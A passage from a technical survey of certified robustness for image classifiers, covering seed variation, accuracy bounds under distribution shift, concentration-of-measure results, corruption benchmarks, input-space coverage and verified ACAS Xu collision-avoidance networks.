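For ten networks trained to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, however, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, and the correlation between halves ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Le and Cao conclude that a seed that gives good results may not do so on new data. A simpler explanation is that these networks differed less, so 50 images were too few to rank them reliably. Ten networks are also too few to measure a correlation well. The 95% interval around 0.31 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

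The 28.9-point spread may not be typical of certified networks, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, with nothing to make the networks robust or easy to verify. The spread was also largest where the certified share was falling steeply. Between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, the mean certified share fell by about 30 points for each 0.001. At that rate, a difference of 0.001 (a seventh of the radius) in how far the networks can be certified is enough to produce a spread of this size.

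Some of the spread may also come from the verifier, because Le and Cao counted only proofs it completed within five minutes. The 12 MNIST networks Bosman and colleagues studied had mean critical ε values four to ten times larger than 0.007. Their architectures differed from those Le and Cao used, but the gap suggests that many of the failures at 0.007 were unfinished proofs.

Networks trained for certification vary much less between runs. Kaulen and colleagues retrained each selected configuration with three seeds, and the largest standard deviation was about 0.5 points. Sun and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 smoothing networks three times at each noise level and found standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.44 points in certified accuracy. Three runs give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation, but the estimates are consistently small across many settings. Training directly for robustness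 probably reduces the variation, although these experiments also differed from Le and Cao's in their data, radii and numbers of test images.

This weakens Le and Cao's broader criticism. They list 11 papers on certified robustness that report improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and argue that the variation between seeds makes such gains unconvincing. But nearly all of those papers train networks specifically for certification, so their gains shouldn't be judged against the spread among ordinary networks. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points per run, an improvement of 5 points is far too large to be explained by the choice of seed.

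Small improvements can be due to chance differences between training runs. Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference of more than 0.5 points from earlier results as significant, but if two equally good methods each had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs, single runs of them would differ by more than 0.5 points about half the time. Kaulen and colleagues also trained each configuration only once during their search, so lucky runs were more likely to be selected. After retraining, some of the selected configurations were worse than others in both ordinary and certified accuracy. Fixing the random seed does not fully remove this variation, because computations on graphics processors can still differ slightly.

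Training settings can affect results more than random seeds do. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, an earlier benchmark reported 67.6% ordinary accuracy and 57.1% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found settings for the same method that gave 76.3% and 60.9%. Other settings raise one kind of accuracy but lower the other, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend comparing methods by the whole range of trade-offs each can reach.

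A certified accuracy therefore applies to one set of weights, not to an architecture or a training method. Variation between seeds does not weaken the result for a developer who deploys exactly the network that was tested. After retraining, even with the same code and data, the developer has to run the certifier again because the old certificates no longer apply.

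## What certified accuracy implies about total error and shifted inputs

Even if developers deploy the same network they tested, its inputs may change, for example because a lens gets dirty, a new camera replaces an old one, or an attacker alters the images. Certificates support some conclusions about accuracy on the changed inputs, provided the developers know how far the inputs have moved.

### When every input moves by at most r

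Suppose that inputs x with true labels y come from the original distribution, and that something changes each x into a new input x'. The distance from x to x' is at most r, in the norm of the certificates, and the true label of x' is still y. If x is certified correct at radius r, then x' lies in its certified region, so f(x') = f(x) = y and the new prediction is also correct. Therefore

accuracy on the changed inputs ≥ certified accuracy at radius r on the original distribution.

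The cause of the changes doesn't matter. They may be random, or an attacker who knows every weight in the network may choose each one.

Certified wrong predictions also stay wrong within the certified radius, so certificates give an upper limit on accuracy as well as a lower one. The ResNet-50 from the earlier ImageNet table was certified correct on 47.6% of the test images at ℓ2 radius 0.5 and certified wrong on 7.0%. If each image changes by at most 0.5 and keeps its label, the network's accuracy on those images is between 47.6% and 93.0%. The certificates don't narrow this range further because they don't establish whether the predictions on the other 45.4% of the images would be right or wrong.

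The bound fails if the changes alter the true labels, as they did for most of the hand-edited MNIST digits.

### When inputs move by κ on average

Real changes rarely move every input by the same distance. Let D be the distance a random input moves, and suppose we know only that its mean, κ, is small. Since D is never negative, Markov's inequality gives P(D > r) ≤ κ/r. If the probability were higher, the inputs that move farther than r would be enough to push the mean above κ.

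A changed input is certain to get the right answer if the original was certified correct at radius r and moved by at most r. The probability that both hold is at least the probability of the first minus the probability that D exceeds r. With A(r) for the certified accuracy at radius r,

accuracy on the changed inputs ≥ A(r) − P(D > r) ≥ A(r) − κ/r.

For the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported on ImageNet at r = 0.5, an average movement of κ = 0.05 gives

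0.49 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.39.

Accuracy on the changed inputs is at least 39%, or about 34.5% if the calculation starts from the lower end of the sampling interval. No higher bound follows from the 49% alone, because the other 51% of images might all be misclassified already, and an attacker could use the whole budget to move a tenth of the images by just over 0.5 each.

The inequality holds at every radius, so a developer with the full robustness curve can pick the radius that gives the best bound. In the previous section, 60 of every 100 images had a certified radius of 0.6 under Network A, and 35 had a radius of 0.4. For κ = 0.05, the bound is 60% − 10% = 50% at r = 0.5, but 95% − 12.5% = 82.5% at r = 0.4.

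Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a related bound for a classifier that adds random noise to each input once and returns the network's answer, without a vote. They measure the change by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into the other. They set the distance between inputs with different labels to infinity, so the bound applies only if labels are preserved. With Gaussian noise of strength σ, accuracy changes by at most

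2Φ(κ/(2σ)) − 1.

The proof compares the noisy copies of x with those of x'. If the two inputs are a distance d apart, the distributions of their copies overlap except for a share 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1, so the chance of a right answer differs by at most that share. This bound is concave in d, so its average over all inputs is at most its value at the average distance.

For κ = 0.05 and σ = 0.25, accuracy falls by at most 8.0 percentage points. The classifier with 49% certified accuracy used this noise level, so this bound can be compared with the Markov bound. If an image has a certified radius of at least 0.5, the classifier must be right on at least Φ(0.5/0.25) = 97.7% of its noisy copies. It also predicted another 18% of the images correctly with a smaller radius, so it was right on more than half of their copies. Its accuracy on a single noisy copy is therefore at least 0.49 × 97.7% + 0.18 ×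 50%, or about 57%, which leaves at least about 49% after the shift. This is ten points better than the Markov bound, before accounting for sampling error. However, Kumar and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to overall accuracy, not to the stability of any single prediction.

The same method works for changes other than adding numbers to pixels. Kumar and colleagues measure the size of a colour shift by the factors that multiply the red, green and blue values. A classifier that looks at one randomly chosen colour channel has a guaranteed accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 under colour shifts of any size, because rescaling the channel to a maximum of 1 undoes the shift. The method requires specifying the family of changes in advance, and Kumar and colleagues leave harder cases such as weather to future work.

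For most natural shifts, nobody knows κ. Photographs from a new camera, for example, have no originals to compare with. Estimating κ from two finite collections of photographs will usually give a large value even if both come from the same camera, because few photographs in one have a near-duplicate in the other. Neither bound covers a change in class frequencies. If a car moves to a region with twice as many yield signs, small changes to the old images cannot produce the new distribution, and a network that classifies yield signs poorly will do worse there.

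### From certificates to total error

Certified accuracy also puts an upper limit on ordinary error, because a certified correct prediction isn't an error. If the data have a Gaussian distribution, the limit is much lower.

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction. Let ρ be the share of inputs that aren't certified correct at ℓ2 radius r. Let E be the error set, the set of all inputs whose predicted class differs from their own true label, and let μ be its probability. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) recommends this definition of error for studying adversarial examples in general, and applies it to uniformly distributed inputs.

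If true labels are constant within certified regions, a certified correct input has no error within distance r. Every input within r of E therefore belongs to the share ρ. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a minimum for how many such inputs there are. As Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, state it, the set of inputs within r of E has a probability of at least

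Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ).

The minimum occurs when E is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The data follow a bell curve in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so moving the boundary outwards by r adds r/σ inside the brackets. Any other error set with the same probability has at least as many inputs within r of it.

Since this probability can't exceed ρ, Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ ≤ Φ⁻¹(ρ), and so

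μ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ρ) − r/σ).

If 30% of inputs lack a correct certificate (ρ = 0.3) and r = σ, then Φ⁻¹(0.3) is −0.524 and the network misclassifies at most Φ(−1.524), or about 6.4%, of all inputs.

Developers seldom need such a bound, because the labelled test set that gives ρ also gives the error rate directly. The bound would be useful for errors too rare to measure. With ρ = 0.1% and r = 2σ, it is about two in ten million, which is too low to detect with 10,000 test images. But a claim about such rare errors depends on the data being Gaussian even in the extreme tails.

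Images aren't Gaussian in this sense. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so r/σ would be 2 at radius 0.5. The smoothed classifier with plain noise training in the previous section had a certified accuracy of 45.7% at that radius, so ρ is 54.3%. With these values, the formula would allow an error rate of at most 2.9%, but the classifier failed on 31.3% of the test images, counting abstentions as failures.

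The main fault in that calculation is that it treats pixels as independent. The pixels of a photograph tend to be bright or dark together, so images vary far more in some directions than in others. Prescott and colleagues prove that, for a Gaussian with unequal spread, σ in the ℓ2 formula becomes the standard deviation in the direction of greatest spread. If the average brightness of CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the standard deviation in the direction that brightens all 3,072 numbers equally would be 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. A radius of 0.5 is small compared with that, so for ρ = 0.3 the bound is 27%, only slightly below the trivial bound of 30%.

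Prescott and colleagues also tested real images, without assuming a Gaussian distribution, by searching for half-spaces that contain about 5% of the CIFAR-10 images and have as few others as possible nearby. The best one held 5.2% of the test images, and 6.3% were inside it or within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. A classifier that was wrong exactly on that half-space would misclassify 5.2% of the images, with only 6.3% in or near the error region. So no general argument about CIFAR-10 can use an uncertified share of 6.3% to guarantee an error rate much below 5.2%. When they ran the same search on 784-dimensional Gaussian data, the best half-space held 5.2% of the data, and 26.4% was inside it or within an ℓ∞ distance of one standard deviation.

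### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

Most researchers have used isoperimetric inequalities in the opposite direction, to show that if a network makes even a few errors, many inputs must be close to one. With Gaussian data and an error rate of 1%, at least half of all inputs are within 2.33σ of an error. This is a short distance, since a typical input in 3,072 dimensions is about 55σ from the centre. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves a general version by showing that a certain amount of change to the inputs is enough to turn half of them into errors, and that a further amount does the same for nearly all the rest.

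Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar result that doesn't need any initial errors. They consider images as points in a cube, with every number between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest value of a class's probability density, relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. If the classifier assigns at most half the cube to that class, then the share of its images that are misclassified or have an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε is at least

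1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give the bound in this form in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, after correcting a minor error in the original statement.

Certified accuracy can be used to test whether real images meet the assumptions. Suppose that ten equally common classes each filled a tenth of the cube evenly, so that U = 10. At ε = 1, at least 93% of the images in every class would be vulnerable, except possibly in one class, since a classifier can assign more than half the cube to only one class. Even if that class had no vulnerable images, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 could not exceed about 16%. Randomized smoothing has reached 28.6% at that radius on CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10's classes can't be spread out that evenly.

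*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) turned this observation into a theorem. If some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under ℓ2 changes of size ε, then for at least one class, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images lie in a small set. That set's volume is at most e^(−nε) times the volume that the classifier assigns to the class, where n is the number of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such data localized. Localization alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the small sets for different classes are also far enough apart, but they don't show how to find it in general.

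Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization on AI-generated images and photographs of vegetable seeds and food. They fitted a box around each class and wrote its volume as e^(−λn). For the seed photographs, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. With volumes this small, U is so large that the inevitability bound falls below zero and gives no information.

The increase with resolution may be partly an artefact. At 96 × 96 pixels, an image has 27,648 dimensions, and most classes had only a few hundred original images. The researchers rotated, cropped and otherwise altered these to make at least 30,000 images per class, which is barely more than the number of dimensions. A box around so few points is likely to be too thin in many directions. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value of λ, which would have to be below about 0.0003 for the bound to be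 informative at the attack sizes in their experiments.

Despite the localization, attacks became easier at higher resolution. For one classifier of seed photographs, the mean squared change per input value at which 90% of attacks succeeded fell tenfold as resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data's geometry or the networks' design is responsible. An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that resolution alone is not the cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same relative to image size. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training.

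These results don't rule out classifiers that are both accurate and robust on photographs, but they don't prove that anyone can train one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the theorem about spheres as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

The Gaussian inequality does apply exactly to random noise added to an image, because researchers choose the noise's distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied it to noisy copies of single images. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of copies with σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. On CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. The networks they tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had adversarial examples at about the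 distance predicted for a linear classifier with the same error rate in noise.

### Everyday changes are larger than usual radii

The movement bounds need changes smaller than the certified radius, or at least small on average. Many changes that a person would hardly notice are larger. Adding three brightness levels out of 255 to every number in a CIFAR-10 image changes it by

(3/255) × √3,072 ≈ 0.65

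in ℓ2 distance, which is already outside a ball of radius 0.5. A 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 numbers, so a single brightness level gives a distance of 1.52. ℓ∞ balls handle uniform brightness better, since a radius of 8/255 allows a change of eight levels everywhere.

Shifting an image slightly can produce a large distance in either norm. If the left half of a 32 × 32 image is black and the right half is white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes one column of 32 pixels from one extreme to the other in all three colours. The ℓ2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, and the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. Even if the two halves differed by a tenth of the full range, the ℓ2 distance would be 0.98.

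A certificate at the original image gives no information about the network's answer after such a change. The answer may well be right, but only a test on changed images can show how often.

### Certified networks on corrupted images

The standard test of CIFAR-10 networks on shifted inputs is CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra et al., 2021) tested three kinds of smoothed classifier on it and grouped the corruptions by spatial frequency. High-frequency corruptions, such as noise, change from one pixel to the next, while low-frequency ones, such as fog or a change of contrast, vary slowly across the image.

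On fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast, the average certified radius fell by up to 54% at the highest severity. It fell much less on noise and other high-frequency corruptions. The images were still recognisable, since other networks built to withstand corruptions kept high accuracy on them. On test images with added faint wave patterns of ℓ2 size 4, the average radius was always below 0.3 for patterns of low and middle frequency. The averages alone don't show how much of the fall came from lost accuracy.

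Training smoothed classifiers on images with random pixel noise exposes them to many high-frequency changes but few low-frequency ones. This probably explains much of the pattern. Sun, Mehra and colleagues improved the results by also training on low-frequency changes.

A method that raises certified radii on clean images may not improve accuracy on corrupted ones. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), which introduced CAT-RS, compared several training methods on CIFAR-10-C. SmoothAdv, which trains a smoothed classifier on adversarial examples, did not improve mean accuracy over plain noise training. CAT-RS did better, so raising certified radii doesn't have to conflict with improving accuracy on corrupted images.

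Results are more mixed for networks trained for ℓ∞ certificates. *CTBENCH* (2024) tested them on MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to MNIST digits while leaving them recognisable. Certified training generally kept more of the original accuracy than ordinary training, but both certified and adversarial training failed on brightness changes. These networks had certified accuracies of about 98% at a radius of 0.1 and 94% at 0.3 on clean digits. The methods' ranking by certified accuracy also did not predict their ranking on corrupted digits.

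However, *MNIST-C* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, reported that three adversarially trained networks had significantly lower mean accuracy on the corrupted digits than an ordinary network, although similar training was known to help on CIFAR-10-C. A mean over all corruptions can hide large gains on some and large losses on others, and the *CTBENCH* results contain both. Developers who expect a particular change, such as darker images in the evening, should test their networks on it.

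Shifts can also make a certificate weaker evidence that a prediction is correct. Franco and colleagues repeated their traffic-sign experiment with blurred, rotated and rescaled images. The table gives the same measure of association as in the original experiment; 50% means no association.

| Change to the images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Association | Accuracy, adversarial training | Association |
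|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Blur | 91.7% | 79.7% | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotation by up to 30° | 63.8% | 69.0% | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Rescaling by a factor of 0.1 to 1 | 38.6% | 50.9% | 38.6% | 54.4% |

On rescaled signs, both networks were wrong more than half the time, and the certified radius was almost useless for finding the errors. A user who relied on certificates to filter out mistakes would therefore have little help detecting them once they became common.

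Certificates also exist for rotation and scaling. Franco and colleagues computed some with a tool that bounds the network's output over every angle in a range, but only for ranges up to 5° in either direction. The computation was too slow for them to explore many ranges.

### Inputs far from the training data

The bounds so far concern altered versions of familiar inputs, but a deployed classifier may also receive an input that belongs to none of its classes. If a network trained on traffic signs receives a photograph of a frog, every class it can return is wrong, even if the prediction is certified.

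Franco and colleagues prove that certificates are easy to obtain far enough from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. From some point on, αx stays in one region for good. There, the gap between the scores of classes k and t is

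α(v_k − v_t)·x + (a_k − a_t),

where v_k and v_t are the weights for the two classes in that region and a_k and a_t are the constants. For almost every x, one class has the largest v·x, so its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. The weights no longer change, so the distance to the nearest change of class grows too, as long as the certified region stays inside the linear region.

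The linear classifier from the first section shows the effect. Its certified radius is 2 at (4, 2), (120 + 80 − 10)/5 = 38 at (40, 20), and 398 at (400, 200), although nothing about that last point makes the classifier's answer more trustworthy.

Franco and colleagues found the same linear growth when they multiplied one input to a neural network by factors of up to 10,000. They acknowledge that such large inputs are unlikely in practice, since the values in image files lie between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that unfamiliar photographs, which stay within that range, are easier to certify than familiar ones.

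To find out, they tested networks on images from other datasets. They ranked familiar and unfamiliar images by certified radius and calculated the AUC, which is roughly the chance that a random familiar image has a larger radius than a random unfamiliar one. They compared this AUC with those of four standard detectors, which use the network's scores or internal values to detect inputs unlike the training data.

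| Training data and method | Unfamiliar images | AUC, certified radius | AUC, standard detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 | 18.9% | 97.7–99.9% |
| Traffic signs, outlier exposure | SVHN house numbers | 34.2% | 97.3–97.7% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 55.4% | 54.1–73.8% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial training | SVHN house numbers | 70.3% | 80.0–89.0% |
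| Traffic signs, noise training | CIFAR-10 | 60.4% | 60.9–67.1% |
| MNIST digits, ordinary training | Handwritten letters | 81.9% | 79.3–91.4% |
| MNIST digits, noise training | Japanese characters | 90.2% | 86.9–89.7% |

The worst results came from a network trained with outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images to the training data so that the network learns to treat them differently. The detectors separated traffic signs from unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, but the certified radius had an AUC of 18.9%, which means that the CIFAR-10 images usually had larger radii than the signs. At the radius where 95% of the traffic signs had certificates, 99.3% of the CIFAR-10 images did too.

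Franco and colleagues suggest that outlier exposure makes the scores change more smoothly around unfamiliar images and less smoothly around familiar ones. That would fit how certificates work. A detector can flag an image because all its scores are low, but a certificate depends only on whether the order of the scores can change. Even a narrow lead is stable if the scores barely change when the input does.

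Without outlier exposure, certified radii did about as well as the detectors in several cases. For the digit network trained with noise, they were slightly better than all four detectors at telling digits from Japanese characters. For the traffic-sign networks on CIFAR-10 images, the results were similar mostly because the detectors did poorly, with some not far above 50%. Certificates also required much more computation. Checking 1,000 images at one radius took about 20 minutes on the largest network, and the ranking needed many radii. Franco and colleagues recommend using a separate detector alongside the certificates.

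## How much of the input space certified regions cover

Each certified region contains a vast number of inputs, but how much of the input space 10,000 certificates cover depends on the measure used. Coverage can be measured by volume, which counts all possible inputs equally, or by probability under the data distribution, which weights inputs by how likely they are to occur.

### The share of volume

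A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 is a smaller cube with sides of 16/255, or about 0.063. Its share of the whole is at most

(16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴.

The share is even smaller if the image has very dark or very bright pixels, because part of the ball then lies outside the cube. Together, 10,000 such balls would fill at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰ of the cube, even if none of them overlapped.

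The balls fill so little of the cube mainly because it has 3,072 dimensions, not because their radius is small. A ball of radius 0.25 spans half of every side and still fills only 2⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵, of the cube. A box that spans 99% of every side fills about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it.

These figures don't show that certificates are useless. Almost every point in the cube is an image of random coloured noise that no camera would produce, and certificates are unnecessary there for a classifier of animals and vehicles. A large share of volume wouldn't be reassuring either, since the certified regions of a constant classifier fill the whole cube.

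Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, leave out the noise and consider only the space near real data. They assume that real inputs lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An attacker who can move any real input by up to ε can then reach every point within ε of the surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that balls of radius ε around n sampled inputs cover at most a share of roughly

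(2π/(d − k))^(k/2) × εᵏn/V

of those points, where d is the dimension of the space, k is the dimension of the surface and V is the surface's size (its area, if k = 2). For a fixed number of balls, the share approaches zero as d − k grows.

One experiment uses flat planes, with training points √2 apart on a square grid and ε = 1. Every point on a plane is within 1 of a grid point, so the balls cover the planes completely. But if the space has 502 dimensions, the formula implies that the balls cover less than 1% of the region within distance 1 of a plane. This is because half of that region is more than 0.9986 from the plane, and at that distance a ball of radius 1 extends only about 0.05 from its centre in directions parallel to the plane.

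Certifying a dense sample of real inputs therefore doesn't certify altered versions of the inputs between them, though the network may still classify those versions correctly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on adversarial examples inside such balls and measured average accuracy over a range of attack sizes. The average fell from 94% with 10 extra dimensions to 87% with 500, much less than coverage did.

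### The share of new inputs

For a network in use, the relevant measure is the probability that a new input from the data distribution falls inside an already certified region. Developers who have certified images x₁, …, xₙ with radii r₁, …, rₙ can estimate this probability by drawing m held-out images and computing the fraction that lie within rᵢ of some xᵢ. The binomial interval used earlier for certified accuracy gives the estimate's margin of error. If none of 10,000 new images falls inside a certified region, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.04%.

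The new images must not include the centres of the regions, because every centre lies in its own region. Developers with no spare images can instead check whether each certified image lies in another image's region.

Published distances between images suggest that certified regions cover almost none of the input space for photographs. In *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, Maciazek and Allison (2025) studied whether attackers can recover training images from a network's weights. To decide how close a reconstruction must be to count as a recovery, they measured the typical distance from a held-out image to its nearest training image of any class. The table converts their averages to the scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the square root of the middle one.

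| Dataset | Mean squared difference per number | Typical difference per number |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0174 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0321 | 0.18 |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 0.0304 | 0.17 |

The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference between corresponding numbers, so it can't be smaller than this typical difference. For CIFAR-10, the typical difference is 0.18, nearly six times the usual radius of 8/255. The corresponding ℓ2 distance is √(3,072 × 0.0321), or about 9.9, while the certificates discussed earlier mostly had radii of 1 or less. Randomized smoothing with σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies can't certify any radius above 3.8.

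For MNIST, the figure of 0.13 does not rule out coverage at radii of 0.3 or 0.4. The true ℓ∞ distances between digits are probably much larger, because a single pixel that is inked in one digit and blank in the other makes the distance close to 1.

These are averages, and some images may have near-duplicates. If 5% of the held-out images had an exact copy in the training set, the average could still be 0.0321. Certified regions could therefore cover a few percent of a real dataset, almost all of it images the developers had in effect already seen.

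Park and colleagues found that every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 away from every training image of another class. A test image that fell inside a training image's region at radius 8/255 (about 0.031) would therefore share that image's class.

### Why certified accuracy does not need coverage

A certified accuracy of 64% can be a good forecast of the share of new images that will be correctly classified and certified, even if none of them falls inside an old region, because the certifier computes a new region around each image. Similarly, a manufacturer can burn out 500 fuses it will never sell to estimate what share of its other fuses work.

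The individual certificates have almost no further use after the test, unless an attacker starts from one of the test images. If a system stored 10,000 certified regions to avoid running the certifier on new photographs, almost none of those photographs would fall inside a stored region.

A claim about every possible input requires certified regions to cover the input space. Certified accuracy allows a share of failures without showing where they are, which may be unacceptable in an aircraft.

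### How many regions full coverage would take

To cover a cube with ℓ∞ balls of radius r, one can divide each side into intervals of length at most 2r and put a ball on every combination of intervals. With d inputs, this takes

⌈1/(2r)⌉ᵈ

balls, where the brackets mean rounding up. No arrangement needs fewer.

| Number of inputs | Radius | Intervals per side | Balls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 10 | 10⁵ |
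| 5 | 0.005 | 100 | 10¹⁰ |
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.1 | 5 | about 10⁵⁴⁸ |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 16 | about 10³⁶⁹⁹ |

At a millisecond per ball, 10⁵ balls take less than two minutes. For images, no plausible increase in computing speed would make a difference.

Covering only the surface on which real data lie would take fewer balls, but the number still grows exponentially with the surface's dimension. If the surface has 20 dimensions, halving the radius multiplies the number of balls by about a million.

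Knowing how a classifier behaves between samples reduces the number of samples needed to guarantee that it is correct near the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider classes that lie on surfaces at least 2R apart and ask how densely one must sample them to guarantee correct answers everywhere within ε of the surfaces. If we know only that a classifier is correct within R of each sample, every point on the surfaces must have a sample within R − ε. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the class of the closest sample, a sample within 2(R − ε) of every point is enough. In their example with two parallel k-dimensional planes, the first case requires at least on the order of 2^(k/2) times as many samples as the nearest-neighbour classifier.

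Even with few inputs, stability certificates can't cover the whole input space unless the classifier is constant, because no certificate can hold for a region that a boundary between classes crosses. Dividing each of five inputs into ten intervals gives 100,000 regions, and a single flat boundary perpendicular to one axis typically crosses a tenth of them. Halving a crossed region along every axis gives 32 smaller regions, and the boundary still crosses 16 of them. Further splitting shrinks the uncertified part but never removes it. To cover the whole space, developers need another way to handle the boundaries, or they need to certify a property that allows the predicted class to change within a region.

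### Aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers have come closest to full coverage with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table, but the table is too large for current aircraft computers. Neural networks trained to reproduce the table take up far less memory. Each of the early networks has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Separate networks handle different values of the time to closest approach and the previous advice.

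*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) recounts how verification of these networks developed. The verifier Reluplex, published in 2017, checked ten properties of them. Such a property can cover a range of distances, angles and speeds, rather than a small ball around one recorded situation. It can also permit more than one piece of advice, so it can hold even where the network switches between two acceptable answers. But ten properties don't establish that the network gives the right advice in every situation, and Reluplex's running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

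In 2021, Damour and colleagues combined a network with part of the original table. They fixed both speeds, set the time to closest approach to zero and divided the other three inputs into 304,000 boxes. For each box, they used verifiers to try to prove that any advice the network could give there was consistent with the table. Where the proof failed, the system stored the table's entries for that box and used them instead of the network. The combined system therefore has a guarantee at every point of this reduced input space, including those in boxes that contain boundaries.

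Christensen and colleagues call such a combination a safety net, and they used a simpler method to build one for two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. They ran the networks on every point of a grid and compared each output with the table. The horizontal system has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each (32 × 41 × 41), and the vertical system has nine networks with 4,053,465 points each, for a total of about 38.6 million checks.

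The networks output the correct advice at 99.65% of the horizontal grid points and 97.77% of the vertical ones. A lookup table stores the correct answers for the rest, so the combined system is correct at every grid point. The vertical system stores roughly 800,000 corrections, which take up 99.4% of its memory.

The check establishes both correctness and stability. The original table defines the correct answer at every grid point, although the advice can only be as good as the table. In use, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point before looking up the advice. This provides stability, because all situations that round to the same point get the same answer.

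Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee of correctness holds only on the grid. If the 41 bearings are evenly spaced around the full circle, they are 9° apart, so rounding can change a bearing by up to 4.5°. The original systems interpolate between grid points, so near a change of advice they may give different advice than they would at the nearest grid point. Christensen and colleagues leave coverage of the continuous space to future work, although Damour and colleagues' boxes already cover the continuous space for a smaller problem.

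The grid is also much smaller than a real aircraft would need. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of situations, with both speeds free to vary, would take about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of ACAS Xu. At 20 microseconds per point, the time they measured for the horizontal system, one pass would take under seven hours. Exhaustive checking is therefore still possible for this kind of problem, but not for CIFAR-10, which has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ storable images and no table of right answers.

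### Weighting cells by expected use

When nobody can check the whole space, developers can concentrate on the parts where inputs are likely to fall. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the input space into small cells and estimate two numbers for each cell i. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in the cell, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in the cell that the network misclassifies. The probability of an error on the next input is then

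λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ.

Suppose there are three cells. The network is certified correct throughout cell A and makes some errors in the other two.

| Cell | Probability of use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 2% |

The total is 2.25%, and nearly all of it comes from the least-used cell. If use of cell C rises to 20%, with 50% for A and 30% for B, the total becomes 8.3%, although the network hasn't changed. Developers can recalculate the total for a new environment without retesting the network, as long as the failure rate within each cell stays the same.

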